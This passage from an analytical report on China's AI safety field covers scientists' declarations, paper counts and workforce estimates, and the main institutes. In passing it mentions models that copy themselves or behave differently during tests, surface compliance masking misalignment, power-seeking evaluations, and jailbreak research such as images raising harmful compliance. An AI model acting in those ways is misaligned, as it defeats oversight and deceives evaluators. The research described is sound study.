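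Yao and Zhang signed again in April 2026, this time the London Declaration from the fifth dialogue, which dealt mainly with misuse. The signatories warned that criminals and other non-state groups with minimal capacity would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) presents the signing as a university achievement, which suggests that taking part carried little risk for them at home.

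One of the London recommendations asks for legally binding thresholds that would delay the release of models with dangerous cyber abilities. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), whose title names Bengio, Yao and Zhang, gives the full text. The signatories considered such delays especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. China's leading companies publish many open-weight models. Zhang and Yao therefore endorsed a limit that would fall heavily on their own country's developers, which is better evidence of conviction than a general appeal for cooperation.

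Chinese scientists also help to run projects of this kind. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a 14-member steering committee that includes Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Xue, Zhou and Concordia's Brian Tse. All of them took part as individuals, not for their employers.

### Long timelines and nearer harms

Some of these scientists think human-level AI is a long way off. Zhang Yaqin said in December 2025 that AI would not match humans for at least another 20 years. Huang has consistently put the date at about 2045. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, said in November 2025 that AI would not surpass humans for "a very long time". Colville contrasts these forecasts with those of the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI, which have spoken of superintelligence by 2027 or 2028.

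Scientists who expect human-level AI to take decades can still take its risks seriously. Zhang Yaqin made his forecast less than two months after signing the superintelligence statement and four months before signing the warning about cyberattacks. An existential risk "in the coming decades" is consistent with AI matching humans in 2045, and AI can help a criminal break into a hospital's computers without matching humans at everything else.

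The timeline affects which safety work seems urgent. Researchers who share Wu's view have less reason to spend the next five years on controlling superintelligence, and may prefer Zhang Bo's subjects, such as fraud and unreliable systems. Both they and the researchers working on superintelligence could sincerely say that they care about AI safety, but Concordia would probably count only the second group's papers.

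### The rejection of a slowdown in September 2026

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower frontier AI development in an essay published on 12 September 2026. He wanted China to cooperate on a global slowdown, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world and asked the United States to keep its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China.

Beijing's response was hostile. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, and an article in *China Daily*, another state newspaper, called it a "self-serving bid for profit". Chen Yixin, the minister of state security,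 discussed some of the gravest risks from AI in his own essay and indirectly criticised American laboratories.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China concludes that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. Chen's essay supports her conclusion, since a security minister would have had little reason to discuss risks he thought were imaginary. Zeng's interview supports it too. Eight months earlier, the Party's newspaper had printed a call to slow the race to superintelligence, in a proposal that came from a Chinese scientist and worked through Xi's initiative. Beijing objected to a slowdown that an American company had proposed together with chip controls, so its reaction doesn't show how it would treat a slowdown without those controls.

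The reaction is even weaker evidence about scientists, because it came from officials and state media. But it may affect what scientists say next. Since September, a Chinese researcher who supports slowing down has had to avoid sounding like Amodei, so fewer public calls for a pause would not necessarily mean that fewer researchers wanted one.

### Do the leaders speak for the field?

Senior scientists don't seem to differ much from their colleagues on whether AI is dangerous. The honoured scientists in Zeng and Sun's survey were about as likely as other respondents to see an existential risk in strong AI. But the leaders who sign statements have gone further than their colleagues in calling for action. Huang signed the pause letter, while most respondents to the Chinese poll about it did not support a pause, and people working on large models were the most likely to oppose one.

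Leaders can also influence the field by deciding what their institutions work on. The Beijing Academy and the Shanghai AI Lab are both state-backed laboratories whose heads speak publicly about risk. Zhang Hongjiang, then the Beijing Academy's chairman, signed the 2023 request that developers spend a third of their research budgets on safety. Huang, the current chairman, has called for as much investment in responding to risks as there is passion for development, though he doubted this was realistic. Yet Logogram finds that the academy has not been a major producer of safety research, whereas Zhou's Shanghai AI Lab has. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a director's spending is a better guide to a laboratory's priorities than the director's public statements.

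There are some signs that concern about AI risk spreads through institutions. Five of the people who signed at Venice or Shanghai work at institutes led by Yao or Zhou, including He Tianxing, an assistant professor at Tsinghua, and three research scientists at the Shanghai AI Lab. Their senior colleagues may have encouraged them to sign. But Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Zhou's laboratory were partners in the 2025 meeting, so the organisers could have invited safety researchers they already knew. Yang Yaodong, another younger signatory, runs an alignment laboratory at Peking University, so he would have needed little persuading.

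Senior figures have had a clearer effect on institutions that deal with foreign governments. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the China AI Safety and Development Association is a coalition that represents China abroad, advises its government, and gives Fu Ying and other well-connected experts a formal platform. It doesn't appear to be set up to test frontier models independently, so it probably hasn't created many research jobs.

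After Xi spoke at the World AI Conference, a contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* wrote that it was not yet clear whether such speeches would speed up technical safety research or bring tighter control of the industry. A professor's signature on an open letter is a much weaker signal than a speech by Xi, and it comes with no funding.

No known study has asked younger Chinese researchers whether a senior scientist's warnings influenced their choice of topic. Doctoral students working on AI deception under Yao or Zhou may have chosen the topic because the director's warnings persuaded them or because a grant funded it, or they may have joined the laboratory because it already did this work.

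## How much AI safety research does China publish, and how many people is that?

Chinese researchers published 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, according to Concordia AI, compared with about six a month in 2023. Publishing at the April 2026 rate probably involves around 2,000 people a year, most of them part-time, whose combined hours on safety equal about 500 full-time jobs. The paper counts come from published data, but the conversion into people depends on assumptions, and changing all of them at once can move the full-time figure to below 100 or above 1,600.

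### How Concordia builds its count

For the spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia collected papers released between April 2023 and May 2024, including preprints (papers posted online before peer review). It kept a paper if Chinese authors contributed substantially and the paper studied a large model or an AI model for scientific research. Work on stopping a chemistry model from designing poisons therefore qualifies, even if the model isn't a chatbot.

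Concordia then sorted the papers into four research directions, adapted from the taxonomies of Dan Hendrycks, an American safety researcher. Alignment covers what AI systems tend to do and whether their actions benefit society. Robustness is resistance to attacks and other disturbances. Systemic safety covers wider risks such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes. Monitoring includes testing models for dangerous abilities, explaining their internal workings (interpretability), and finding trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

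To identify key research groups, Concordia looked at the last two or three names on each paper. These "anchor" authors are usually the senior people who guided the work. A group made the list if at least one member was an anchor author on three or more of the papers. When Concordia applied this rule in 2024, it dropped five groups from its earlier list, merged two Tsinghua teams whose safety work had the same leader, and added four others, for a total of 11.

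The rule identifies productive supervisors but is a poor guide to the size of their teams. A professor with four students and a laboratory with a hundred staff each count as one group. A paper whose three anchor authors work at different universities can help all three qualify for the list, but a large team that publishes two frontier safety papers a year does not qualify.

In eight of the 11 groups, at least one anchor author had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or appeared in a Stanford index of the 2% most cited scientists in each field. Concordia calls these measures incomplete and slow to change, but they show that established scientists were supervising much of the work by 2024. Students at those universities who wanted to write about safety could find a well-known supervisor.

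### From six papers a month to 57

The latest figures come from Concordia AI's 2026 edition, as reported in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia released that edition on 14 July with an interactive website, according to the archive of its *AI Safety in China*.

| Period | Frontier safety papers a month | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
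| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 | Average |
| Six months to May 2024 | Nearly 15 | Average |
| June 2025 | About 36 | Single month |
| April 2026 | 57 | Single month |

EconoTimes reports Concordia's totals but not its inclusion rules, so it is unclear whether Concordia changed those rules after 2024. A change would matter most for the number of key groups, which rose from 11 to 28, with 20 of the 28 at universities. Even if the threshold stayed at three papers, more groups would reach it as everyone published more.

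The monthly counts are easier to compare, though two of them cover only a single month. AI researchers tend to post papers in bursts around conference deadlines, so April in one year and June in another may not be equally busy. The mid-2026 rate that Labenz gives in Cognitive Revolution is consistent with the monthly counts, but it isn't independent confirmation because it comes from Concordia's own database.

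Labenz also puts the 2023 figure at "a couple" of papers a month, while Concordia's 2024 report gives an average of six from April onwards. Using six instead of two as the starting point lowers the estimated growth in output from more than 25-fold to between nine- and tenfold. Labenz may have been describing the first months of 2023, before the period the 2024 report covers.

Growth has slowed since the initial surge, though it is still very fast for an academic subject. Between mid-2023 and early 2024, the monthly count grew to two and a half times its size in about seven months, a rate that would double it about every five months. Between June 2025 and April 2026 it rose by 58%, a rate that would double it in about 15 months.

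Some of the growth would have happened without any new interest in safety. Concordia counts only work on frontier models, and researchers of every kind have been moving to large language models. *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports that the number of English-language articles on large language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024. A laboratory that had spent years on tricking image classifiers would have entered Concordia's database when it tried the same thing on a chatbot, even though its staff were doing roughly the same work as before.

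### Which subjects grow and which stay small

Alignment was the most common subject in 2024, and interpretability was among the least common. Concordia says the lack of interpretability papers is partly because many researchers in that area study models too small to count as frontier models. The database excludes papers on those models, so China had more people interested in how neural networks work than it suggests.

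Alignment is a broad label, and many of the papers under it would interest a developer who had no worries about AI. For example, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia and a Shenzhen institute gave a model a library of safety guidelines to consult as it answered. Researchers at Tianjin University tested whether developers can control a model's values across languages. Such control would make a model safer, and it would also make it a better product.

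Evaluations for dangerous tendencies are better evidence of concern about catastrophe, because the results are harder to sell. By 2024 Tianjin's OpenEval benchmark included tests for power-seeking, self-awareness and cooperation with other AI systems. The Shanghai AI Lab's SALAD-Bench had more than 200 questions on biological and chemical harm, malware, attacks on infrastructure and psychological manipulation. The lab also works on the regulator's idea of good conduct. It had published FLAMES, which tests models for ordinary harmlessness and for Chinese values such as harmony.

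Interpretability has grown since then. Labenz picks out two papers from March 2026. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* starts from the problem that a model may comply on the surface while its internal representations remain unaligned. *SafeSeek* offers a new way to find the components that a model's safe behaviour depends on, because earlier methods relied on rules of thumb that don't generalise well.

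Robot safety is another newer subject, which Labenz considers slightly more typical of China. *When Alignment Fails* (November 2025) showed that altered inputs can make vision-language-action models fail. These models turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into a robot's movements. Six months later the same group published a partial remedy, *STRONG-VLA*, which first trains a model to withstand altered inputs, then trains it on the task.

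Labenz thinks nearly every Chinese paper he read has a close American counterpart, and he heard Chinese researchers say that American and British organisations had inspired them. This makes Chinese and Western counts easier to compare, since people in both places seem to mean similar things by safety research. His list doesn't show how much work each subject gets, though, because he chose the titles to illustrate a range. He also saw a talk on confining dangerous abilities to removable parts of a model and could find no paper on it, so counts of papers missed some work that was already under way in July 2026.

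### A count more than ten times larger

ETO's Research Almanac uses a much broader definition and counts far more Chinese safety papers. It defines AI safety research as work aimed at making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. ETO includes research on robustness, explainability, bias, fairness, alignment, monitoring, and the testing of systems in use. A study of whether an X-ray classifier still works on a new hospital's scanner would count under ETO's definition but not Concordia's.

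ETO uses software to sort the articles. Analysts first labelled a sample by hand. The team then wrote simple rules based on keywords and other clues, such as the year of publication, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time on a test sample. They used the combined rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on it, and ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in their collection. ETO warns that the classifier sometimes flags articles that don't belong, and treats all its totals as estimates.

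By this method, ETO found that organisations in China contributed to 6,772 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, and organisations in the United States to 11,829. The annual total grew by 365% in China and 66% in the United States over the period. If both grew at a steady rate, China published about 2,100 such articles in 2024 and the United States about 2,500.

Concordia's rate in spring 2024 is equivalent to about 180 safety papers a year, less than a tenth of ETO's 2,100. Nearly all of the gap must come from differences in how the two define safety research, and both figures are defensible for 2024.

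The larger set probably doesn't include all of the smaller one, either. ETO usually leaves out research agendas, and public policy articles are less likely to meet its definition. *Towards AI-45° Law*, the roadmap that sets out Zhou Bowen's principle, is probably missing from the count of more than 2,000 articles, though it is one of the best-known Chinese statements on frontier safety.

### China's share of world output

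China published 6,772 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024, or 12% of the world total. The United States published 21%, and Germany came third with 5%. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that China's share was also 12% for 2018 to 2023, but six-year totals are slow to show recent growth. An article with authors in both China and the United States counts once for each country.

China does somewhat better among the most cited tenth of articles, where its share was 16% and the American share 30%. Tsinghua University contributed to 145 of these articles, more than any other institution, compared with Carnegie Mellon's 126. China's share of highly cited safety work fell over ETO's three editions, from 20% in *The state of global AI safety research* to 18% and then 16%. The American share fell much further, from 58% to 30%. Some of both declines may come from ETO's improvements to its data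 on authors' employers.

Safety is one of China's weaker subjects within AI. Chinese organisations have authors on 19% of articles about autonomous systems, slightly more than the United States, and on 15% of articles that apply AI to medicine. ETO's *The state of global AI research* ranks China first in overall AI research output. A more recent chart, Dror Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*, shows that China contributed to roughly twice as many AI papers as the United States in 2025.

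China publishes about twice as many AI papers as the United States, but it published 57% as many safety articles from 2019 to 2024, or about 85% as many in 2024 alone if the steady-growth estimate is right. By this rough comparison, an American AI paper was between two and four times as likely as a Chinese one to be about safety as ETO defines it. The true gap is probably smaller, because ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, while Poleg's source may include some of them.

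A gap of that size might mean that Chinese AI researchers are less interested in safety. It could equally reflect what their grants pay for, or the large amount of applied work in fields such as manufacturing and medicine, which raises the total number of AI papers. The gap was closing quickly by 2024, as the number of safety papers by Chinese researchers had more than quadrupled in five years.

### From papers to people

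The number of people behind a set of papers can be estimated in two steps:

People = papers a year × authors per paper ÷ papers per author

Full-time equivalents = people × share of working time spent on safety

Suppose Chinese researchers publish 540 frontier safety papers a year with eight authors each, for a total of 4,320 author listings. If each author appears on two of the papers, that is 2,160 people. If 80% of them work in China, about 1,730 people in the country published on frontier safety that year. If they spend a quarter of their time on it, their work equals about 430 full-time jobs.

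All five inputs in this example are illustrative, but Concordia's data can replace one of them, the number of papers. If output grew steadily from 36 papers in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026 and kept growing at that pace, Chinese researchers published about 590 papers in the year to June 2026. A full year at the April rate would produce 684. The other four inputs remain assumptions, and the table shows how the result changes when they do.

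| Case | Papers a year | Authors per paper | Papers per author | Working in China | Share of time | People in China | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 540 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% | 1,730 | 430 |
| Year to June 2026 | 590 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% | 1,890 | 470 |
| April 2026 rate for a year | 684 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 25% | 2,190 | 550 |
| April rate, smaller teams | 684 | 5 | 2 | 80% | 25% | 1,370 | 340 |
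| April rate, busier authors | 684 | 8 | 3 | 80% | 25% | 1,460 | 360 |
| Every input low | 540 | 5 | 3 | 70% | 15% | 630 | 95 |
| Every input high | 684 | 10 | 1.5 | 90% | 40% | 4,100 | 1,640 |

The number of papers is the only input with a source, but it makes relatively little difference. Using 684 instead of 540 raises both results by about a quarter. Team size and the number of papers per author matter more, and the average number of papers per author is hard to guess because it varies so much. A senior professor may be on 15 safety papers in a year, while most of the students who did the experiments are on one. Since there are many more students than professors, the average could easily be below two.

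Some of the assumptions are also connected. Somebody who writes three safety papers a year presumably spends more time on safety than somebody who writes one. But the table keeps the share of time at 25% when the number of papers per author rises to three, so the full-time figure probably falls too far.

Estimating full-time equivalents avoids this problem, because three of the inputs combine into one, the amount of work in each paper. If a paper has eight authors, who each work on two papers a year and spend a quarter of their time on them, it takes one year of full-time work (8 ÷ 2 × 0.25). For example, one student could work on it for six months, two others for two months each, and five more people for about two weeks each. The number of full-time equivalents is then the number of papers, times the years of work in each, times the share of that work done in China.

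The lowest and highest estimates in the table look unlikely. The low case implies that an average safety paper takes three months of one person's work, and the high case implies more than two and a half years. If the average is between six and 18 months, 590 papers with 80% of the labour in China represent about 240 to 710 full-time equivalents. That is the most defensible range for mid-2026, although nobody has measured how long these papers take.

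Under the same assumptions, the rate of nearly 15 papers a month in spring 2024 corresponds to about 580 people, or 145 full-time equivalents, so the workforce would have more than tripled in two years. If language models now help researchers write code and draft papers faster, each paper takes less labour than it did in 2024, and the workforce has grown by less than that.

### A check against research groups

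The total can also be estimated from the number of research groups. If the 28 key groups each have 25 people who publish on safety, together they have 700. With 15 people each they would have 420, and with 40 each they would have 1,120. These group sizes are also illustrative. Concordia requires only one productive senior author per group, and real teams probably range from a professor with a few students to the Shanghai AI Lab, which contributes to about one in ten of the papers.

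Concordia said in 2024 that the key groups produced a substantial portion of the papers, but gave no percentage. If they produce half, and have 700 people, the whole field would have about 1,400. That is a quarter below the 1,890 estimated from the paper count for the year to June 2026, so the paper method may overestimate slightly. The average key group would need 34 people publishing on frontier safety for the field to reach 1,890 with half the papers coming from key groups, and that is a lot for a typical university team.

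The two estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak evidence because both start from guesses. Assuming 34 people per group would make them match exactly. The group-based estimate still helps rule out the highest numbers. If 4,100 people in China published on frontier safety in a year, and key groups accounted for half of them, those groups would need to average more than 70 people each.

### How large is that beside the rest of the field?

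About one in ten AI authors in China may now do some work on frontier safety in a given year, though this work takes up a much smaller share of the profession's total time. The total number of AI researchers in China is uncertain, but the University College London survey's mailing list of 99,516 AI authors gives a rough guide. If 15% to 19% of them worked in China, as ETO's figures for medicine and autonomous systems suggest, the list included between 15,000 and 19,000 researchers there.

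The 1,890 people would be 10% to 13% of that total, and the 470 full-time equivalents would be about 3%. Both percentages are probably too high, because the list includes only authors who posted their papers online, stops in early 2024, and leaves out the many engineers who build AI systems and never publish. Even so, 3% is close to ETO's estimate that safety made up about 2% of AI research worldwide between 2018 and 2023, though ETO defined safety much more broadly.

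The paper method gives an equally rough estimate of the size of the worldwide safety field. If China does 12% to 16% of the world's frontier safety research, in line with its shares of ETO's broader category, then 470 full-time equivalents in China imply 2,900 to 3,900 worldwide. This assumes that a safety paper takes the same amount of labour everywhere. The estimate includes academics who work on safety part-time, so it isn't comparable with counts of staff at dedicated safety organisations, which leave out most of those academics.

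To compare frontier work alone, Labenz asked Claude and another chatbot how many safety papers the United States or the English-speaking world produces, and they suggested between 50 and a few hundred a month. He recognises that this estimate is crude. The range is too wide to settle much, because at the bottom China would already have caught up, and at the top it would have perhaps a fifth of the output. The estimate does fit his conclusion that the English-speaking countries are ahead by some multiple, but not by a factor of ten.

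### Who is missing and who shouldn't be there

Company engineers are the largest group missing from these estimates, because firms seldom publish what they do. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models from nine Chinese developers, and notes that the companies could have run tests privately. Companies do publish some research, and Tencent contributed to 162 articles in ETO's broad count and Alibaba to 125. But nobody can infer the size of a company's safety staff from its papers.

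People who write safety standards, draft policy or test models for the government are mostly missing too, since Concordia's database is for technical research. Most people who work on smaller models are also missing, as are those who want to do safety research but have not yet published any. If paid positions are as scarce as Corvino reports in ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, most people who wrote these papers already had an academic post or a place on a doctoral programme, and the count leaves out those who gave up because they couldn't find a position.

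Other papers inflate the total. Concordia's 2024 report counted as alignment research a paper from Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research arguing that developers should align AI agents with human intentions, with changes in the agents' environment, and with limits on the agents' time and money. Keeping an agent within its budget is useful, but it is more ordinary engineering than protection against severe harm. Researchers also have a reason to present general reliability work as safety research when safety is in fashion, and a database that classifies papers by their stated topics will include some of this work.

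ETO's broad count is more exposed to this problem because its classifier learned partly from keywords and can pick up an article because the right words appear in its abstract. ETO tries to limit this by requiring safety to be the main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated article isn't enough. It also treats articles that mainly report better benchmark scores as less likely to qualify.

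Author lists also distort the figures, because someone who only supplied computing time or commented on a draft still counts as one of the 1,890. This affects the number of people much more than the number of full-time equivalents, which depends on the hours spent on a paper rather than the number of names on it.

Publication counts probably understate how many people in China do any safety work, because companies employ many engineers whose work never becomes a paper. But they may well overstate how many people chose frontier safety out of concern about it, since some authors were assigned to the subject.

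## Which universities and state institutes do the work?

Outside companies, most Chinese safety research happens in universities and a few state-backed institutes. Hardly any of these employers has safety as its main purpose. According to ChinaTalk, the largest state institutions with a safety role are the Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and the standards committee TC260, and safety is one function among many at each. Safety work has to compete with their other work for money and staff.

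### Shanghai AI Lab

The Shanghai AI Lab is the closest thing China has to a large, dedicated safety employer, though it wasn't founded as one. It opened at the World AI Conference in 2020 and receives city funding. Its stated aims are to support China's AI industry and to become a world-renowned source of original AI theories and technologies. Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of the computer-vision company SenseTime, directed it until he died in late 2023. Zhou Bowen, who had spent many years at IBM, took over by mid-2024, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), which looks for Chinese bodies that do the work of the British and American AI safety institutes (AISIs).

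The lab now has a programme called Safety and Trustworthy AI, and in 2026 it released a safety platform, Shu'an. It also builds the InternLM family of language models. The number of people in the safety programme is unknown, but the lab contributes to about one in ten Chinese frontier safety papers. If the average paper takes one person a year, the lab's papers represent about 60 full-time jobs, though co-authors elsewhere do some of that work.

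Much of the work consists of building tests. For MM-SafetyBench, researchers showed that models that accept images are more likely to answer a dangerous question, such as how to make a bomb, if the user attaches a related picture. They then wrote a benchmark covering 13 kinds of harmful request. Another study tested whether leading models would help someone synthesise dangerous compounds. The PsySafe project used ideas from the psychology of harmful personality traits to attack groups of AI agents and then defend them.

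These jobs are for machine-learning researchers who can write code and publish. The lab also needs engineers to maintain OpenCompass, its widely used platform for ranking models. OpenCompass mainly measures ability, and only six of its benchmarks were about safety in late 2024, so an engineer who maintains it may do little safety work in a typical week.

In July 2025 the lab and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models. It sets red lines that models must not cross, and lower yellow lines that serve as early warnings. The lab released results from its own risk tests at about the same time. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says these tests build on the best international practice. Setting such thresholds takes knowledge of biology, cyberattacks and policy as well as machine learning, so this work could give the lab a reason to hire from those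 fields, though some of the expertise may have come from Concordia.

The lab's governance work is less visible. In 2022 the lab launched OpenEGLab, a website with a database of AI rules and a demonstration of model testing, but Elmgren and Guest found little activity there in 2024. In July 2024 the lab and the city government announced a joint Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory. Elmgren and Guest suspected that its founders hoped it would become China's official AI safety institute.

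### The Beijing institutes

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence mainly develops models, though it is better known abroad for its leaders' warnings about AI. The city government and the Ministry of Science and Technology fund it. Elmgren and Guest think its most significant contribution to safety is bringing people together. Its annual conference, arguably the most prestigious AI conference in China, held safety forums in 2023 and 2024, and the academy co-hosted the Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

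Some of the Academy's engineers test models for safety. Its FlagEval platform has a "Safety and values" category, which checks whether a model helps with cyberattacks, reveals private information or produces content "harmful to the national image". In October 2024 the category had no test of whether a model could escape human control, although Huang Tiejun, the Academy's current chairman, had been writing about that danger for years. A young engineer who joined because of Huang's warnings could easily have ended up working on something else.

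Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, compare it to a national safety institute but for the Beijing municipality, and say it appears to test Chinese models. It is unusual among Chinese institutes in being devoted entirely to safety and governance. Its size is unclear, and ChinaTalk describes China's independent safety organisations in general as thinly staffed or financially opaque.

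Several other bodies have similar names, but most of them aren't employers.

| Name | What it is | Leading people | Research staff of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | State-funded laboratory that trains models | Huang Tiejun | Yes, but safety is a small part of its work |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | Safety institute for the city of Beijing | Zeng Yi | Apparently, number unknown |
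| Chinese AI Safety Network | Network that Zeng announced in June 2024 | Zeng Yi | None known |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | National network that represents China abroad | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and others | None found in June 2025 |
| AI Security and Governance Expert Committee | Committee of the China Cyberspace Security Association, formed in October 2023 | Vice-chairs from the Beijing Academy and the Shanghai AI Lab | None known |

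### CAICT

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, needs both model testers and policy writers. It has evaluated AI products since 2018. For its 2026 safety assessments, companies register their models, and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publishes the results, as Jeffrey Ding explains in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Companies probably take part largely because a good score helps them sell.

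The tests cover subjects such as gender bias, violent content and "public order and morality". CAICT has also evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. Its testers see many companies' models and help set expectations for the industry. They probably have less freedom than a doctoral student to pursue a strange result, because companies are waiting for certificates.

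CAICT's analysts write reports on the risks of large models, and a 2023 paper on governing these models covered sexist stereotypes, AI-assisted cyberattacks and loss of control. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*, Ding concluded from the 2025 edition of CAICT's safety research report that Chinese scholars and policymakers are very well informed about the field abroad. CAICT also manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which published the companies' safety pledge of December 2024. Analyst jobs at CAICT would suit someone with a background in law or public policy, and they are close to the officials who make the rules.

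TC260 itself offers far fewer jobs. According to AI Safety in China, it set up its AI safety working group in March 2026 under leaders who write standards on top of jobs elsewhere, for example at the national computer emergency response team. ChinaTalk calls the group arguably the most consequential AI safety body in China, so an organisation can have a lot of influence over AI safety there while employing few people.

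### Why CnAISDA added few jobs

The same is true of CnAISDA, the national network. Singer and colleagues trace its origins to the Bletchley summit in November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes. Some Chinese scientists and policy experts wanted China to have one too. At the Beijing Academy's conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea after the American physicist Max Tegmark raised it. The following month, the Party leadership met and called for "an AI safety supervision and regulation system".

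Rival groups then seem to have competed for the role. They set up institutions in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. At the United Nations in September 2024, Zeng showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted the launch of CnAISDA in Paris in February 2025.

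A network meant the government didn't have to choose among the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT and Tsinghua. All four could belong while keeping their own staff and budgets. Canada, France and India had also given the role to groups of existing institutions.

CnAISDA is a network of people who already have jobs, so it offers graduates no new positions. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found that it had no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, and its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. Britain's institute, by comparison, began with £50 million a year and had over 100 full-time staff.

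CnAISDA's main task, representing China abroad, also takes few people. At the 2025 World AI Conference, it hosted the first plenary on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), and companies renewed their safety pledges under its name. A few professors and some administrative staff can organise events like these. Testing frontier models would take engineers, and CnAISDA's members already employ some to do this.

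Membership doesn't prove that an institution employs safety researchers. One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, provides services to the industry ministry and coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues call it the most surprising participant and suggest it may be there to provide administrative support or speak for industrial development.

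CnAISDA could still create jobs indirectly. Singer and colleagues expect it to matter mainly through its member institutions, whose experts gained political capital from the launch. If that helped Tsinghua win money for a new testing group, for example, the new staff would work for Tsinghua rather than CnAISDA.

### The leading universities

Tsinghua probably offers the widest choice of safety work of any Chinese university, in both technical research and policy. Yao heads the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, which runs the elite undergraduate Yao Class, and the newer College of AI, where a safety hub opened in July 2026. Zhang Yaqin's Institute for AI Industry Research has also published on alignment. Xue leads the Institute for AI International Governance, which does policy research and organises international forums. Fu Ying is its honorary chair, and it shares many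 staff with the security centre she leads. None of these institutes works only on safety.

In AI safety, Peking University is best known for alignment. Yang Yaodong's group there led *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, which received 153 citations within a year of its release. Gao Wen, a co-author, directs the Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen, a state laboratory that supplies computing power to researchers. Its scientists have worked on watermarks and on aligning models with people whose preferences differ. But Elmgren and Guest judged the lab less suitable for international cooperation because it also trains people in cyber offence and defence and has close military links. Those links may put off safety researchers who want to work with foreigners.

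Computer scientists at Fudan wrote the papers on self-copying models and on models that behave differently during tests. Fudan also has junior policy posts, including two research assistants at its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance who wrote *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), an analysis of what had changed since the previous year's report. The centre studies AI governance in general, and *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao Xu and colleagues, 2026) is its report for the World AI Conference.

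Shanghai Jiao Tong's technical and policy work on AI safety overlaps with that of other institutions. Its researchers led BeHonest, a benchmark for honesty in language models, with a co-author from the Shanghai AI Lab. The university's school of international and public affairs hosts a 2024 report that describes AI safety as a global public good. Several Chinese institutions published the report, and Xue was its lead drafter.

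All four universities must also set up AI ethics committees to review projects. Ten government bodies issued rules in April 2026 that require this of universities, research institutes and companies, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). This is responsible AI work, and it will involve many academics who would not call themselves safety researchers. Universities will probably give it to existing professors as an extra committee duty, so it may create few new posts.

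### What an academic career does to an interest in safety

People usually enter safety research in China through a doctorate, a track that ChinaTalk calls underfunded, so they need a supervisor who works on the subject. If, for illustration, each of the 20 key university research groups accepted three new safety students a year, they would offer 60 places a year in total. Other professors also publish on safety, but students who join them may find that safety is a sideline for them.

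A student's interests also have to fit the professor's. In Cognitive Revolution, Labenz says he kept asking whether anyone in China was trying to build an AI's values from Chinese philosophy, perhaps through a Confucian version of the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, but he found nobody. One professor explained that his generation were all engineers and had never really studied philosophy. Labenz was in China for only two weeks and may have missed someone, but a student with this idea would struggle to find a supervisor, however motivated they were. They would more likely be steered towards getting models to follow clear rules reliably, which Labenz found to be the usual approach there.

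Academic careers also depend on publications, and some kinds of safety work produce papers much faster than others. A student can design a new jailbreak or benchmark and publish it within months. Maintaining a testing platform for years, or checking whether someone else's safety method works, adds less to a CV. This may help explain why so many of the Shanghai and Beijing groups' best-known projects are benchmarks, though benchmarks are popular everywhere, and regulators and companies want them too.

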